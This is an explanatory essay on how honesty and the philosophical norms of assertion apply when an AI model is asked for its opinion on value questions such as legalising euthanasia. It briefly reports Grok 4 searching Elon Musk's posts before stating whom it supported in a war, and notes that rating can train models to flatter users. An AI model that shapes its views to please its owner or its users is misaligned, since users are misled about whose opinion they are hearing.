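# What honesty requires of an AI model asked for its opinion on questions of value

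## What is a model being asked when someone asks for its opinion?

People ask AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whom to support in a war, how to vote and whether a medical practice is wrong. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers often sum up what they want from such models as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Most explanations of honesty define it as stating what is true or stating what one believes. Both definitions are hard to apply to a value-laden question, meaning one whose answer depends partly on what is good, right or preferable. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have true answers, and it is unclear whether a language model believes anything.

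Suppose a user asks a model, "Do you think euthanasia should be legal?" Euthanasia here means a doctor ending the life of a patient who has asked to die, usually to stop suffering. The user may want several different things.

The user may partly want facts. Records from the Netherlands and Belgium, where doctors may lawfully perform euthanasia under set conditions, help show how many people choose it, what illnesses they have and whether safeguards work. The user may also want to know what other people think, such as how many adults favour legalisation or what Catholic and utilitarian writers have held. These are also facts, but they are facts about opinions, and a poll can't establish whether the majority is right.

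That still leaves the value judgement. Two people could agree on every figure from the Netherlands and still disagree about the law, and more figures might not bring them closer, because one gives more weight to a dying adult's choice and the other to the risk that some patients will feel pressured into choosing death.

Taken literally, the words "do you think" add a question about whether the model has an opinion and what it is. Between people, this literal reading rarely matters. Someone who asks a friend "Do you think I should have the operation?" wants advice about the operation, and is interested in the friend's state of mind mainly as a way to get that advice. The literal reading can matter more with a model, because it might explain the case for and against legalisation very well and have no opinion to disclose.

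"Who do you support?" and "Who should one support?" differ in the same way. A football fan can answer the first question with the name of the local club and have no view on which club a stranger ought to follow. A citizen can support her own country in a war while thinking it is in the wrong. "Nobody" is a complete and possibly true answer to the first question, but it doesn't answer the second. The wording mattered in practice in July 2025, when Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, searched for Musk's posts before answering whom it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

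### Assertion, honesty and truthfulness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting something as claiming that it is the case. An assertion also invites others to rely on it. For example, someone who tells a driver that the Brooklyn Bridge is jammed with traffic expects the driver to take another route. Philosophers use the term "norm of assertion" for the condition a speaker must meet to assert something properly, and they disagree about whether that condition is knowledge, belief or something else.

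Honesty means saying only what one believes and not trying to mislead. Truthfulness means saying only what is true, whatever one believes. For AI, the contrast goes back to Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards that the statements of AI systems should meet. They define three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
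- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, while an honest system with false beliefs may not be. A system that has no beliefs and makes no statements is trivially honest, undeluded and truthful, so Evans and colleagues want developers to aim for usefulness too. A model that declines to give a view on euthanasia breaks neither the honesty rule nor the truthfulness rule.

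Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) show how far the two can come apart. George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. He believes it and it is false, so he is honest but wrong. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", set in the Spanish Civil War, Fascist guards ask the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks that Gris is with his cousins, and tells the guards that he is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Ibbieta's statement was true but insincere. (Philosophers who write about lying often use "truthful" for a statement that the speaker believes, so in their vocabulary George is the truthful one.)

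A speaker can believe what she says and still be dishonest in the everyday sense. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary, who had a date with Valentino the night before, replies that he has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. Her reply is true and she believes it, so it passes all three of the formal tests above, but she is trying to mislead John. A model could mislead someone about euthanasia in the same way, by citing only the accurate figures that favour one side.

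Evans and colleagues recommended truthfulness over honesty as the standard for AI. One reason was that nobody could reliably tell what a system believes, or whether the word "belief" applies to it. Another was that responsibility can be split across an organisation. A company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that other staff know to be false, so that the company has lied although the spokesperson has not. They also noted that a developer could get around an honesty standard by inducing a system to believe a falsehood, which it would then state honestly.

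The loophole is at least as wide for opinions. A developer who wanted a model to argue for legal euthanasia could train it to hold that conviction, if models can have convictions, and the model would then be honest in voicing it. A truthfulness standard closes the loophole for factual claims, because an outside judge can compare the claim with the world. It is much less clear what the judge should compare "Euthanasia should be legal" with.

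### Reporting and endorsing

A speaker can state an opinion without holding it. To report a view is to say that some person, group or tradition holds it, while to endorse a view is to put it forward as one's own. "The Catholic Church teaches that euthanasia is always wrong" is a report, and it is true if the Church teaches that. "Euthanasia is always wrong" endorses the teaching. Both sentences are assertions, but someone who trusts the report learns about Catholic doctrine, while someone who trusts the endorsement comes away with a view about euthanasia.

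A model can endorse a view without saying "I think". If it answers the euthanasia question with "Yes, with safeguards", almost any listener would take that as the model's own view. Leaving out an attribution has the same effect. "Supporters argue that legalisation respects patients' choices" is a report, but it becomes an endorsement if the model drops "Supporters argue that".

A speaker who adds "I think" to an endorsement tells listeners something about herself, but she is still endorsing something. A friend who says "I think you should have the operation" can hardly disown the advice later by explaining that she was only describing her state of mind. When a model says "I think euthanasia should be legal", the statement can therefore go wrong in two ways, because the model may have no such opinion and because the opinion may be mistaken.

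### Can an opinion about euthanasia be true?

Whether "mistaken" is the right word depends on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Four positions matter for the euthanasia question.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this independence with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon regardless of what people think, but its being worth $1,000 depends on what they think. For a realist, whether permitting euthanasia is right or wrong doesn't depend on what people think either, so everybody could be wrong about it.

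Relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to some standard, such as a person's or a group's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* explains. "Euthanasia should be legal" could be true by a Dutch liberal's standard and false by a Catholic bishop's. A relativist still thinks the claim is true or false once the standard is fixed.

Expressivism is the view that moral claims express attitudes rather than describe facts. A. J. Ayer, who defended an early version in 1936, held that saying "Stealing money is wrong" is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. On this account, someone who calls for legal euthanasia is expressing support for it rather than reporting that they support it.

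Error theory is the view that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts, but that there are no moral facts. An error theorist regards a moral claim roughly as an atheist regards "God loves you", as an attempt to say something true that fails. On this view, "Euthanasia should be legal" and "Euthanasia should be banned" are both untrue if they are meant as moral claims.

The choice among these views affects who can lie about euthanasia. On the traditional definition, a liar states something that he believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a person who believes her statement is neither true nor false cannot be lying. On that definition, a follower of Ayer who professed support for euthanasia without feeling any would not be lying, though he would surely be insincere.

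### Where a model's answer comes from

People shape a model's answer to whether euthanasia should be legal in several stages, none of which requires anyone to settle the question. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, including sermons, court rulings and parliamentary debates on every side of euthanasia, from which it learns to continue a passage as human writers might. They then adjust its behaviour, usually by a procedure that Yang and colleagues set out. Human raters, or a second model that stands in for them, score the answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model will tend to become balanced if raters like balance and flattering if they like hearing their own opinions. A developer may also write a specification, a document that describes how its models should behave, and use it to guide the ratings and the example answers. Finally,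 a company that offers the model to the public can place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message, such as "take no side on political questions". With a different system prompt, the same trained model may answer "yes", "no" or "I don't take positions on that".

### Questions without an answer key

At the rating stage, a developer has to turn honesty into a score. Yang and colleagues did this with 8,000 trivia questions that had reference answers. They sampled several of a model's responses to each question and calculated the share that contained the reference answer. If the share reached a set threshold, they labeled the question "known", and otherwise "unknown". They gave a score of 1 to correct answers to known questions and to "I don't know" for unknown ones, and 0 to all other responses.

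This procedure was designed only for questions of knowledge. If someone applied it to the euthanasia question, there would be no reference answer for a response to match. The share of correct responses would be zero, so the question would count as unknown and only "I don't know" would earn the point. If someone instead wrote "yes" into the answer key, a model that usually answers "yes" would count as knowing that euthanasia should be legal, and would score as honest for agreeing with whoever wrote the key.

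Some tests of honesty treat opinion questions as unknowns. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang et al., 2024) describes SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions of which 31% count as unknown, including some labelled "completely subjective" and "philosophical". It also describes KUQ, a set of 6,884 questions of which half count as unknown, with "controversial" as one of the labels. Testers prefer a model to decline such questions. That is a defensible way to discourage bluffing, but it treats two different kinds of question alike. "I don't know who will win the election in 2040" admits ignorance of something that will one day be known. "I don't know whether euthanasia should be legal" suggests that there is an answer the model lacks, and an expressivist like Ayer or an error theorist would deny that there is one.

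*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) raises a related objection to scoring models on moral dilemmas, such as those in the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Such dilemmas "have no right answer, by design", so they cannot provide an answer key. Euthanasia is a less clear case, because nobody designed it as a puzzle and a moral realist will insist that it has a right answer. Even so, raters have no agreed way of finding that answer.

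Evans and colleagues proposed a standard that penalises "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. They suggest penalising overconfident statements and allowing suitably hedged ones when evaluators cannot settle a question. In their example, it would be negligent to say flatly that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but acceptable to say that it does not seem to in most places and that many people disagree. The suggestion works here because minimum wages have some effect on employment, even if economists dispute its size, so a speaker can be too confident or not confident enough given the evidence.

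It is hard to say what "probably" measures in "Euthanasia should probably be legal." A realist can read it as the chance that the claim is true. A relativist has to specify whose standard the claim is being judged by. On Ayer's view, the claim is neither true nor false, so it has no chance of being true. An error theorist would consider the claim almost certainly untrue, with or without the "probably."

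*Truthful AI* does not treat moral claims separately, and it uses a deliberately minimal account of truth, in which a statement S is true if and only if S. "Euthanasia should be legal" is therefore true if and only if euthanasia should be legal. Most philosophers would accept this, but it gives a rater nothing to check. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that AI research often takes truth to be a match with reality, and that pragmatist and coherence theories could supply different standards of truthfulness. A developer would still have to choose a theory, and the choice could change which answers count as truthful.

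In practice, expert agreement often serves as the answer key. Owain Evans, the first author of *Truthful AI*, wrote in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that a system that repeats an expert consensus might still count as truthful if the consensus turns out to be false. That is sensible for the boiling point of a compound. But if the question is whether euthanasia should be legal, somebody first has to decide whether the experts are doctors, lawyers, philosophers or priests, and that decision may determine the answer. A developer can instruct a model to be truthful about how many people die by euthanasia in the Netherlands and check its answers against Dutch records. That instruction doesn't determine what the model should answer about whether euthanasia should be legal, or what the developer should check the answer against.

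## What do the rival norms of assertion demand of a speaker?

Comparing an answer with Dutch records shows whether the answer is true. It doesn't show whether the speaker believed it or had good evidence for it, and many philosophers think that a speaker who lacked both did something wrong even if she turned out to be right. They have debated the matter mostly over plain factual claims, where there is little doubt that something makes the claim true or false. Four rules have received most of the attention, with p standing for whatever the speaker asserts:

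- Truth norm: assert p only if p is true.
- Knowledge norm: assert p only if you know that p.
- Belief norm: assert p only if you believe that p.
- Reasonable-belief norm: assert p only if it is reasonable for you to believe that p.

Weiner defends the truth norm in *Must we know what we say?* (2005). Timothy Williamson's book *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000) made the knowledge norm prominent. Benton explains in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion* that Williamson compares asserting something without knowing it to giving a command without the authority to do so.

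Kent Bach defends the belief norm by arguing that assertions express beliefs. Gerken and Petersen, in *Epistemic norms of assertion and action*, point out that Bach also thinks people should believe only what they know. So if someone sincerely repeats a rumour, he can criticise them for believing it but not for saying it.

The reasonable-belief norm comes in several versions. Igor Douven requires that the claim be "rationally credible" to the speaker. Lackey's *Norms of Assertion* (2007) requires that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim, whether or not she does, and that she assert it at least partly for that reason. Jonathan Kvanvig's stricter version requires the speaker to have a justified belief.

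The knowledge norm is the most demanding of the four. On the usual view, people know something only if it is true, they believe it and they have good reason to believe it, so anyone who satisfies the knowledge norm satisfies the others too. The norm also rules out some claims that all the others allow. Suppose a man reads three o'clock from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. He has good reason to believe that it is three, and he is right, but most philosophers would say that he doesn't know it, so only the knowledge norm forbids him to say it. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier.

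Each of the other norms allows something that its rivals forbid. The truth norm lets a person state the result of a coin toss she hasn't seen, if she guesses correctly. The belief norm lets someone assert a falsehood for which he has no evidence, if he believes it. Lackey's norm permits a claim that is false, or that the speaker doesn't believe, if the evidence for it is good.

None of these rules covers everything that can be wrong with a remark. Brian Montgomery, reviewing Sanford Goldberg's book *Assertion*, imagines asking a colleague whether it is still raining and hearing, "Just a drizzle and Io is a moon of Jupiter." The colleague knows both things, but the one about Io is irrelevant. Other considerations can also override the rules. Kvanvig notes in his chapter *Norms of Assertion* that all sides accept breaking a norm of assertion if someone's life is at stake.

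### The case for the knowledge norm

Williamson and his allies rely heavily on evidence from how people talk. For example, "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds contradictory, even though it could easily be true, since it often rains without a person knowing it. The knowledge norm explains this. It allows a speaker to assert the sentence only if she knows both halves. But if she knows the second half, then it is true, so she doesn't know that it is raining.

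The truth norm alone doesn't predict the oddity, because both halves of the sentence can be true together. Weiner therefore combines it with general norms of conversation. A speaker trying to say only true things needs some evidence for them, and if she adds "but I don't know that it is", she seems to take back whatever assurance she has just given. "It is raining, but I'm not certain that it is" also sounds wrong to many people, and Jason Stanley uses such sentences to argue that assertion requires certainty. Williamson replies that ordinary speakers tend to use the same standards for certainty and knowledge. If he is right, it is harder to tell from the oddity alone whether the rule requires knowledge or certainty.

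Lotteries provide another argument for the knowledge norm. Suppose the organisers have drawn the one winning ticket out of a million but haven't announced the number. A friend who knows only the odds says, "Your ticket lost." She is almost certainly right, but many people think she shouldn't say so flatly. Defenders of the knowledge norm say this is because she doesn't know it. The case is harder to explain with norms that require only good evidence, since few everyday claims are as probable on the evidence as hers.

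Weiner again appeals to the norms of conversation. The ticket holder already knows the odds, so a flat "Your ticket lost" suggests that the friend has heard the result. Other philosophers see nothing improper in the remark, including John Turri, who has defended the knowledge norm at length. Benton therefore gives lotteries little weight.

The remaining argument starts from the question "How do you know?", which is a fair response to almost any assertion. The speaker can't dismiss it by saying that she never claimed to know. "Do you know that?" is more aggressive, and "You don't know that!" rejects the claim outright. According to Williamson, all three challenge the speaker's authority, which makes sense if the authority to assert comes from knowledge.

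Critics of the knowledge norm think that "How do you know?" is a request for reasons. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, points out that once a speaker has given excellent reasons, nobody replies, "Those are excellent reasons, but how do you know?" Turri counters that people ask "Do you know what time the meeting starts?" and never "Do you have a reasonable belief about what time the meeting starts?" Mikkel Gerken answers that it is fairly natural to ask someone for a reasonable belief about which horse will win a race. People seem to ask for knowledge when they suppose that somebody has it, and for less when they don't.

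Benton adds evidence from hedging. "Amia went home early, I think" is a weaker claim than "Amia went home early", and "Perhaps Amia went home early; indeed, I know this" sounds strange. This suggests that an unhedged statement presents the speaker as knowing. A user who reads "Euthanasia is legal in Belgium" will take it as a firmer assurance than "I think euthanasia is legal in Belgium."

Graham grants that speakers present themselves as knowing what they assert, but he denies that this reveals a rule. A person who walks into a shop presents himself as interested in buying something, but no rule forbids him to enter without that interest. Graham also describes Peter van Elswyk's proposal that an ordinary declarative sentence contains a silent "I know" as part of its meaning. If so, "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds contradictory because of what the words mean, and no norm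 is needed to explain it.

### False claims made on good evidence

A more direct test of the knowledge norm is to ask whether people who assert something without knowing it do anything wrong. In a case of Turri's, Maria owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which is extremely accurate. A guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner. Maria checks the inventory, which lists one, but this is one of its rare errors. If she says she has the watch, she breaks both the truth norm and the knowledge norm. Douven, Lackey and others think such a speaker does nothing improper.

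Defenders of the knowledge norm reply that a person can break a rule without deserving blame. In another of Turri's examples, a driver named Doreen has just had her car serviced. The speedometer reads 55 miles per hour, the limit, but because of a mechanic's mistake she is really doing 65. She is speeding, though she has an excellent excuse. When Turri and Peter Blouw asked people whether Doreen was in any sense doing something incorrect, only about half said yes. When people could answer that she had broken a rule inadvertently, well over 90% gave that answer. Turri concluded that people often deny that someone broke a rule when they mean that she had a good excuse. Benton thinks the critics' intuitions about speakers like Maria probably rest on the same confusion.

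Graham challenges this reply with a series of surveys. He is interested in the social norm of assertion, the rule that people expect one another to follow and enforce with praise and blame. Turri had found that over 80% of participants thought Maria should not tell her guest that she has the watch when the inventory was wrong, compared with 3% when it was right. This seems to show that people require truth, but "should" can refer either to what a rule permits or to what would achieve the speaker's aim. When Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann repeated the experiment, 89% again said that Maria should not make the claim. They then asked half of these people to choose between two explanations, and 64% chose the explanation that Maria would fail in her intention to tell the truth, even if she broke no rule.

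Marsili and Wiegmann also changed the story so that Maria had already answered, and asked what she should have said. This time 155 of 200 participants accepted her false answer. To find out whether these 155 were merely excusing her, they asked them whether Maria had broken the rules of conversation inadvertently or had not broken them at all, and 139 said she had not broken them. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel asked whether Maria was "permitted" to tell her guest that she had the watch, and nearly 77% of their participants said yes.

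Graham concludes that the social norm doesn't require truth, let alone knowledge. He suggests that knowledge is the standard for a good assertion, while a permissible one requires less. He doesn't regard the experiments as conclusive, and since small changes in wording reversed the majority, it would be unwise to rely much on any one of them. They also can't settle every version of the dispute. Williamson thinks the knowledge norm helps make assertion what it is, as the rules of chess make chess what it is, and a survey of what people permit might not reveal such a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* reports Peter Pagin's objection to the comparison, which is that chess players can settle a dispute by checking the rule book, while philosophers have to argue from intuitions about what sounds odd.

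Graham's distinction is useful for writing rules because it separates what a speaker should aim for from what she may be penalised for. *Truthful AI* makes a similar distinction by proposing to penalise only "negligent falsehoods", a rule that would probably not penalise a system in Maria's position.

### A teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Lackey's best-known counterexample is to the requirement that speakers believe what they assert. Stella, a devout Christian who teaches nine- and ten-year-olds, rejects human evolution because of her faith. She also recognises that the scientific evidence strongly supports it, and she thinks a teacher's duty is to present what the evidence supports. She therefore tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*.

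Lackey calls this a selfless assertion. A speaker makes one when she has evidence good enough for knowledge and appreciates its strength but, for reasons unrelated to evidence, doesn't believe the claim. Stella doesn't believe what she says, so she doesn't know it either, and she violates both the belief norm and the knowledge norm. Lackey thinks Stella deserves no criticism. The children have learned what the evidence supports, and they would have been worse off if Stella had taught them what she believed.

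People normally say what they believe, and they hope that their beliefs follow the evidence. Stella has to choose between saying what she believes and saying what the evidence supports, and she chooses the evidence. By the definitions in *Truthful AI*, her statement is truthful but not honest. It would be harsh to call her a liar, though, since she isn't trying to mislead the children about where humans came from.

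Supporters of the knowledge norm can answer this case in several ways. They can say that Stella breaks the norm but is right to do so because her duty as a teacher outweighs it. They can say that she accepts evolution for the purposes of her job, and that this commitment is close enough to belief. Or they can say that she isn't asserting anything, because a teacher presents the curriculum without personally vouching for it. That last reply has a problem, because the children will rely on what she tells them just as people rely on an assertion.

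But if a pupil asks Stella, "Do you believe that, Miss?", she can't honestly answer "Yes", however good the evidence for evolution, because the question is about what she believes. Under Lackey's norm, she may state the biology but may not say that she believes it. The same applies to any speaker who moves from "p" to "I think that p" and means the second as a report of her own mind.

Lackey's norm also has the practical advantage of being easier to check. Anyone can examine the evidence for a claim about evolution, but it is hard to establish what a teacher privately believes, and harder still what a language model believes, if it believes or asserts anything at all. Some of the difficulty remains, because her norm also requires the supporting evidence to be part of the speaker's reason for making the claim.

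### Standards that vary with the conversation

Some philosophers doubt that one standard fits every assertion. Fleisher observes in *Endorsement and Assertion* that a witness who testifies that Larry was at the park should have seen him clearly, but in casual conversation a glimpse may be enough. Keith DeRose keeps the knowledge norm and explains such cases by arguing that what counts as "knowing" changes with the context. Others let the norm itself change, often starting from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." How much evidence is adequate may depend on what the conversation is for.

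Goldberg argues in *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement* that the standard an assertion must meet depends on what the speaker and hearer mutually believe about the conversation. Roughly, a belief is mutual when each holds it and expects the other to take it into account. If a visitor asks the way to the Empire State Building, both people understand that she will act on the answer, so whoever answers ought to know the way. According to Montgomery, Goldberg's book treats knowledge as the default standard where people share few such beliefs.

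The standard can fall where informed people disagree systematically. Goldberg means disagreement between peers, who regard one another as about equally competent and familiar with the evidence. Such a disagreement is systematic if it belongs to a wider dispute over related matters, at least two of the positions have or could attract a substantial following, and it has lasted for some time with both sides still answering each other's arguments. The dispute about legalising euthanasia seems to qualify, because it is connected to disputes about suffering, personal choice and the duties of doctors, and capable people have defended both sides for decades.

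Goldberg thinks that disagreement of this kind undermines belief. A philosopher who holds a contested view has to admit that people as able as she is have studied the same arguments and rejected it, and that neither side has shown the other its mistake. Unless she can overcome that reason for doubt, she neither knows her view is true nor is justified in believing it. The knowledge norm and Kvanvig's norm would then require philosophers to stop asserting contested views, and Goldberg doesn't accept that.

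Goldberg's solution is that philosophers expect less of one another in these discussions. In ethics they expect a speaker to have reasons that favour her view and to be ready to answer objections, but they don't expect a proof, as they might in logic. Goldberg calls the appropriate attitude "regarding-as-defensible". It requires at least a degree of confidence above one half, which may be too low for belief. A philosopher with this attitude can sincerely say "Euthanasia should be legal" without believing it, but she would be insincere if she didn't think the view was defensible.

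Montgomery proposes to keep the knowledge norm and explain the same cases as conflicts between duties. A parent who calls her child's crayon drawing the most magnificent work of art she has ever seen doesn't believe it, but she may be right to say it for the sake of the child's confidence. Similarly, a philosopher at a conference may have a good reason to violate the knowledge norm, whereas on Goldberg's account she violates no norm.

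Goldberg's lower standard applies only where speaker and listener share expectations. Two philosophers at a conference know that the ethics of euthanasia is contested and that neither will take the other's word for it. Someone who asks about euthanasia at home may not know that specialists disagree, and may accept "Euthanasia should be legal" on the speaker's word. A speaker who can't assume that her listener knows about the disagreement would have to mention it before relying on the lower standard.

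### Putting forward a theory without believing it

Fleisher wants to explain why good researchers argue for theories they have reason to doubt. The biologist Greger Larson and his colleagues published the claim that humans domesticated dogs twice. When a journalist asked how confident he was, Larson replied, "If I was being bold, I'd say it's a 7 out of 10," but he kept defending the theory. Fleisher thinks this was proper, because research goes better when people commit to rival theories, look for evidence and attack one another's arguments.

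Fleisher calls the researcher's attitude "endorsement". He uses the word for a state of mind, a lasting commitment to defend a theory and build research on it, rather than for something a speaker does. A researcher can rationally endorse a theory that she thinks is probably false, provided that she doesn't know it to be false and that pursuing it would help the inquiry, for instance because it is easy to test or too few other people are working on it.

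Fleisher doesn't extend this freedom to everything a researcher says. Suppose a biologist, Gerry, reports the result of a DNA test and then says it shows that humans domesticated dogs twice. She needs strong grounds for the test result because her colleagues will add it to their evidence, but a rational commitment to the theory is enough because they will treat her conclusion as open to debate. Fleisher objects that Goldberg's account, as it stands, sets one standard for a whole conversation, which would allow Gerry to be as casual about the test result as about the theory. He ties the standard to the question each statement answers, so a speaker must meet a high standard when saying what evidence there is but may advocate when saying which theory is right.

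This division suits debates about euthanasia. A campaigner may argue for legalisation with more conviction than the arguments warrant, but she may not state how many patients died by euthanasia last year with more conviction than the evidence warrants.

Fleisher admits that if Gerry may assert a theory she doesn't believe, it seems she should also be able to say, "Humans domesticated dogs twice, but I don't believe that they did," which sounds absurd even at a biology conference. He replies that the sentence sounds absurd everywhere because nobody can rationally believe it, and that saying it would defeat the purpose of advocacy. He compares Gerry to a defence lawyer who says, "My client is innocent, but I don't believe that." In *A Defense of Endorsement*, he later addresses the complaint that people who merely endorse their theories are "spineless".

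The comparison with the lawyer also shows why advocacy needs an informed audience. A jury knows that the lawyer's job is to argue for the defendant, and it also hears from the prosecution. Gerry's colleagues can reject her conclusion and give their reasons. A person who hears a single confident opinion in private, from a speaker she takes to be sincere, doesn't know that she is hearing advocacy and doesn't hear the other side. Fleisher's argument that advocacy improves inquiry gives little support to advocacy of this kind.

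### The norms applied to a claim about euthanasia law

One example is the factual claim "Doctors in this country may lawfully perform euthanasia", said of an imaginary country. Goldberg's flexible standard would normally require knowledge, because people who ask about the law usually mean to rely on the answer, and informed people rarely disagree systematically about whether a statute exists. Under the fixed norms, whether the speaker may make the claim depends on how she came to make it. "Yes" means that the norm allows the claim.

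| The speaker's situation | Truth (Weiner) | Knowledge (Williamson) | Belief (Bach) | Justified belief (Kvanvig) | Reasonable to believe (Douven, Lackey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has read the current statute and believes what it says. The claim is true. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She trusts a good handbook that has confused this country with its neighbour. The claim happens to be true of both. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
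| She trusts a good handbook, but parliament repealed the law an hour ago. The claim is false. | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She believes a groundless rumour. The claim is false. | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| She picks an answer at random without believing it. The claim is true. | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| She has read the statute and sees that it supports the claim, but can't bring herself to believe it. She makes the claim because of the statute, and it is true. | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

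## What can those norms demand when there may be no fact to state?

A country's law determines whether doctors there may perform euthanasia, but not whether euthanasia should be legal. On some metaethical views, no fact determines that. If those views are right, a rule to assert only what is true, or only what one knows, might forbid every answer to the second question or give no guidance at all.

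### Disagreement about taste

Taste is a simpler case, because few people object to the idea that there is no fact about whether sardines are tasty. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, says two people disagree faultlessly if one believes a claim, the other believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity thinks he isn't. Both know the paintings well, and neither seems to be mistaken.

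A short argument appears to show that Felicity and Olivia can't disagree about whether Matisse is better without one of them being mistaken. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake. The same argument applies to disagreements about sardines and euthanasia.

Kölbel escapes it by changing the premise about mistakes. In his version, it is a mistake to believe a claim that isn't true from one's own perspective, and people's perspectives can differ on some subjects but not on others. Someone who enjoys sardines is right to believe they are tasty, and someone who hates them is right to believe they aren't. But if a room contains 25 chairs, nobody is right to believe it doesn't.

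John MacFarlane, who also defends relativism about taste, argues that if truth varies with the person judging, the practical difference lies in what people must later take back. What they may assert stays the same, since a speaker judges by her own taste at the time. At ten, Joey loves fish sticks and says that they are tasty, but by twenty he dislikes them. On MacFarlane's view, Joey's present taste settles whether his claim was true, so he has to retract it, although he did nothing wrong in making it. If his taste as a boy settled it instead, he could let the claim stand. If moral claims work the same way, a woman who campaigned for legal euthanasia and later turned against it would have to withdraw what she said, but not apologise for it.

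Kölbel also considers an argument by Huw Price against treating every subject like taste. Price imagines a community whose members never take disagreement as a sign that someone is wrong. They would have little reason to argue, and would miss the facts and corrections that arguments bring out. Kölbel accepts the point but thinks it would be crazy to demand agreement about the taste of sardines. He concludes that a sensible language allows faultless disagreement on some subjects but not others.

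Disagreements about euthanasia differ from disagreements about sardines because people can choose for themselves whether to eat sardines, but citizens of the same country have to live under the same euthanasia law. *The nature of disagreement* (2021) models even disputes about taste as a kind of incompatibility between preferences. When the preferences are about a law, they also conflict in practice, because parliament can't satisfy both. That gives people a reason to keep arguing about euthanasia even if no fact would prove either side wrong.

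### If there are moral facts

If moral realism is correct, all four norms apply to "Euthanasia should be legal" much as they apply to a claim about the weather. The truth norm permits the claim if euthanasia should in fact be legal. When one person says it should and another says it shouldn't, one of them has broken the norm, though they may never find out which. The belief norm permits both claims if both people are sincere.

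The knowledge norm is much harder to satisfy. Goldberg argues that lasting disagreement among equally capable people gives each of them a reason for doubt. Kölbel raises a related puzzle for realists who think both sides of such a dispute may have reasoned perfectly. If neither side overlooked evidence or made an error, it is hard to see how one of them came to believe something false. He suggests that a truly careful thinker would not have formed a view.

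A realist can reply that good evidence sometimes misleads careful people, as Maria's inventory misled her about her watch. But Maria could have found her error by looking for the watch, and there is no similar way to check whether euthanasia is right. So if realism is true, someone may know whether euthanasia should be legal, but an opponent can claim to know the opposite with equal confidence. The claim that slavery is wrong doesn't have this problem, because informed people no longer disagree about it.

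Whether the reasonable-belief norm permits an assertion depends on how much disagreement counts against a belief. If a person can reasonably hold a view that equally informed people reject, the norm may permit both supporters and opponents to assert their views. If Goldberg is right about disagreement, the norm usually permits neither side to do so.

### If truth depends on a standard

Kölbel lists several ways a relativist could specify the standard behind "Matisse is better than Picasso". It could mean that the speaker prefers Matisse, that he ranks higher by her group's standard of taste, or that he ranks higher by the standard of the experts her society recognises. Similarly, "Euthanasia should be legal" could mean that legalisation fits the speaker's values, her community's values or those of her country's medical ethicists. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

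The truth norm applies to each reading, but an honest speaker also has to make clear which reading she means. Suppose a Dutch liberal tells a Catholic visitor that euthanasia should be legal. Her statement may be true by her standard, yet the visitor may form a belief that is false by his. The problem is worse when a chatbot is asked whether euthanasia should be legal and answers "Yes", because the developer, the user and the user's community may all have different standards.

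Naming the standard turns a value judgment into something close to a report. A bishop who opposes euthanasia could say "By Dutch liberal standards, euthanasia should be legal" without hypocrisy. To endorse legalisation, a speaker also has to say that she accepts those standards.

Kölbel thinks value claims cannot be reduced to claims about the speaker's preferences. Suppose he believes on Monday that Matisse is better and that he prefers Matisse. On Tuesday he studies the paintings and changes his mind. On Wednesday he thinks his first belief was false but his second was true, because he did prefer Matisse on Monday. He could not sensibly think this if the two beliefs had the same content. Kölbel therefore holds that people with different perspectives are judging the same claim, and that only its truth varies between perspectives.

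Relativism makes the knowledge norm easier to satisfy. The speaker needs to know what the relevant standard is and what it implies, and disagreement with people who have other standards gives her no reason to doubt either. She can still get it wrong, since someone who values both personal choice and the protection of frail patients may not know which law her own values favour until she has studied how the safeguards work. The belief norm requires her to believe that the standard supports legalisation, and the reasonable-belief norm requires good evidence that it does.

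### If moral claims express attitudes

Ayer denied that moral claims are true or false. If he was right, the truth and knowledge norms, read literally, forbid all of them, including "Slavery is wrong". A more sensible conclusion is that moral claims, like "Hurrah!", are not assertions of the kind these norms govern. But people do call a cheer insincere, so honesty still requires something of a speaker who makes a moral claim.

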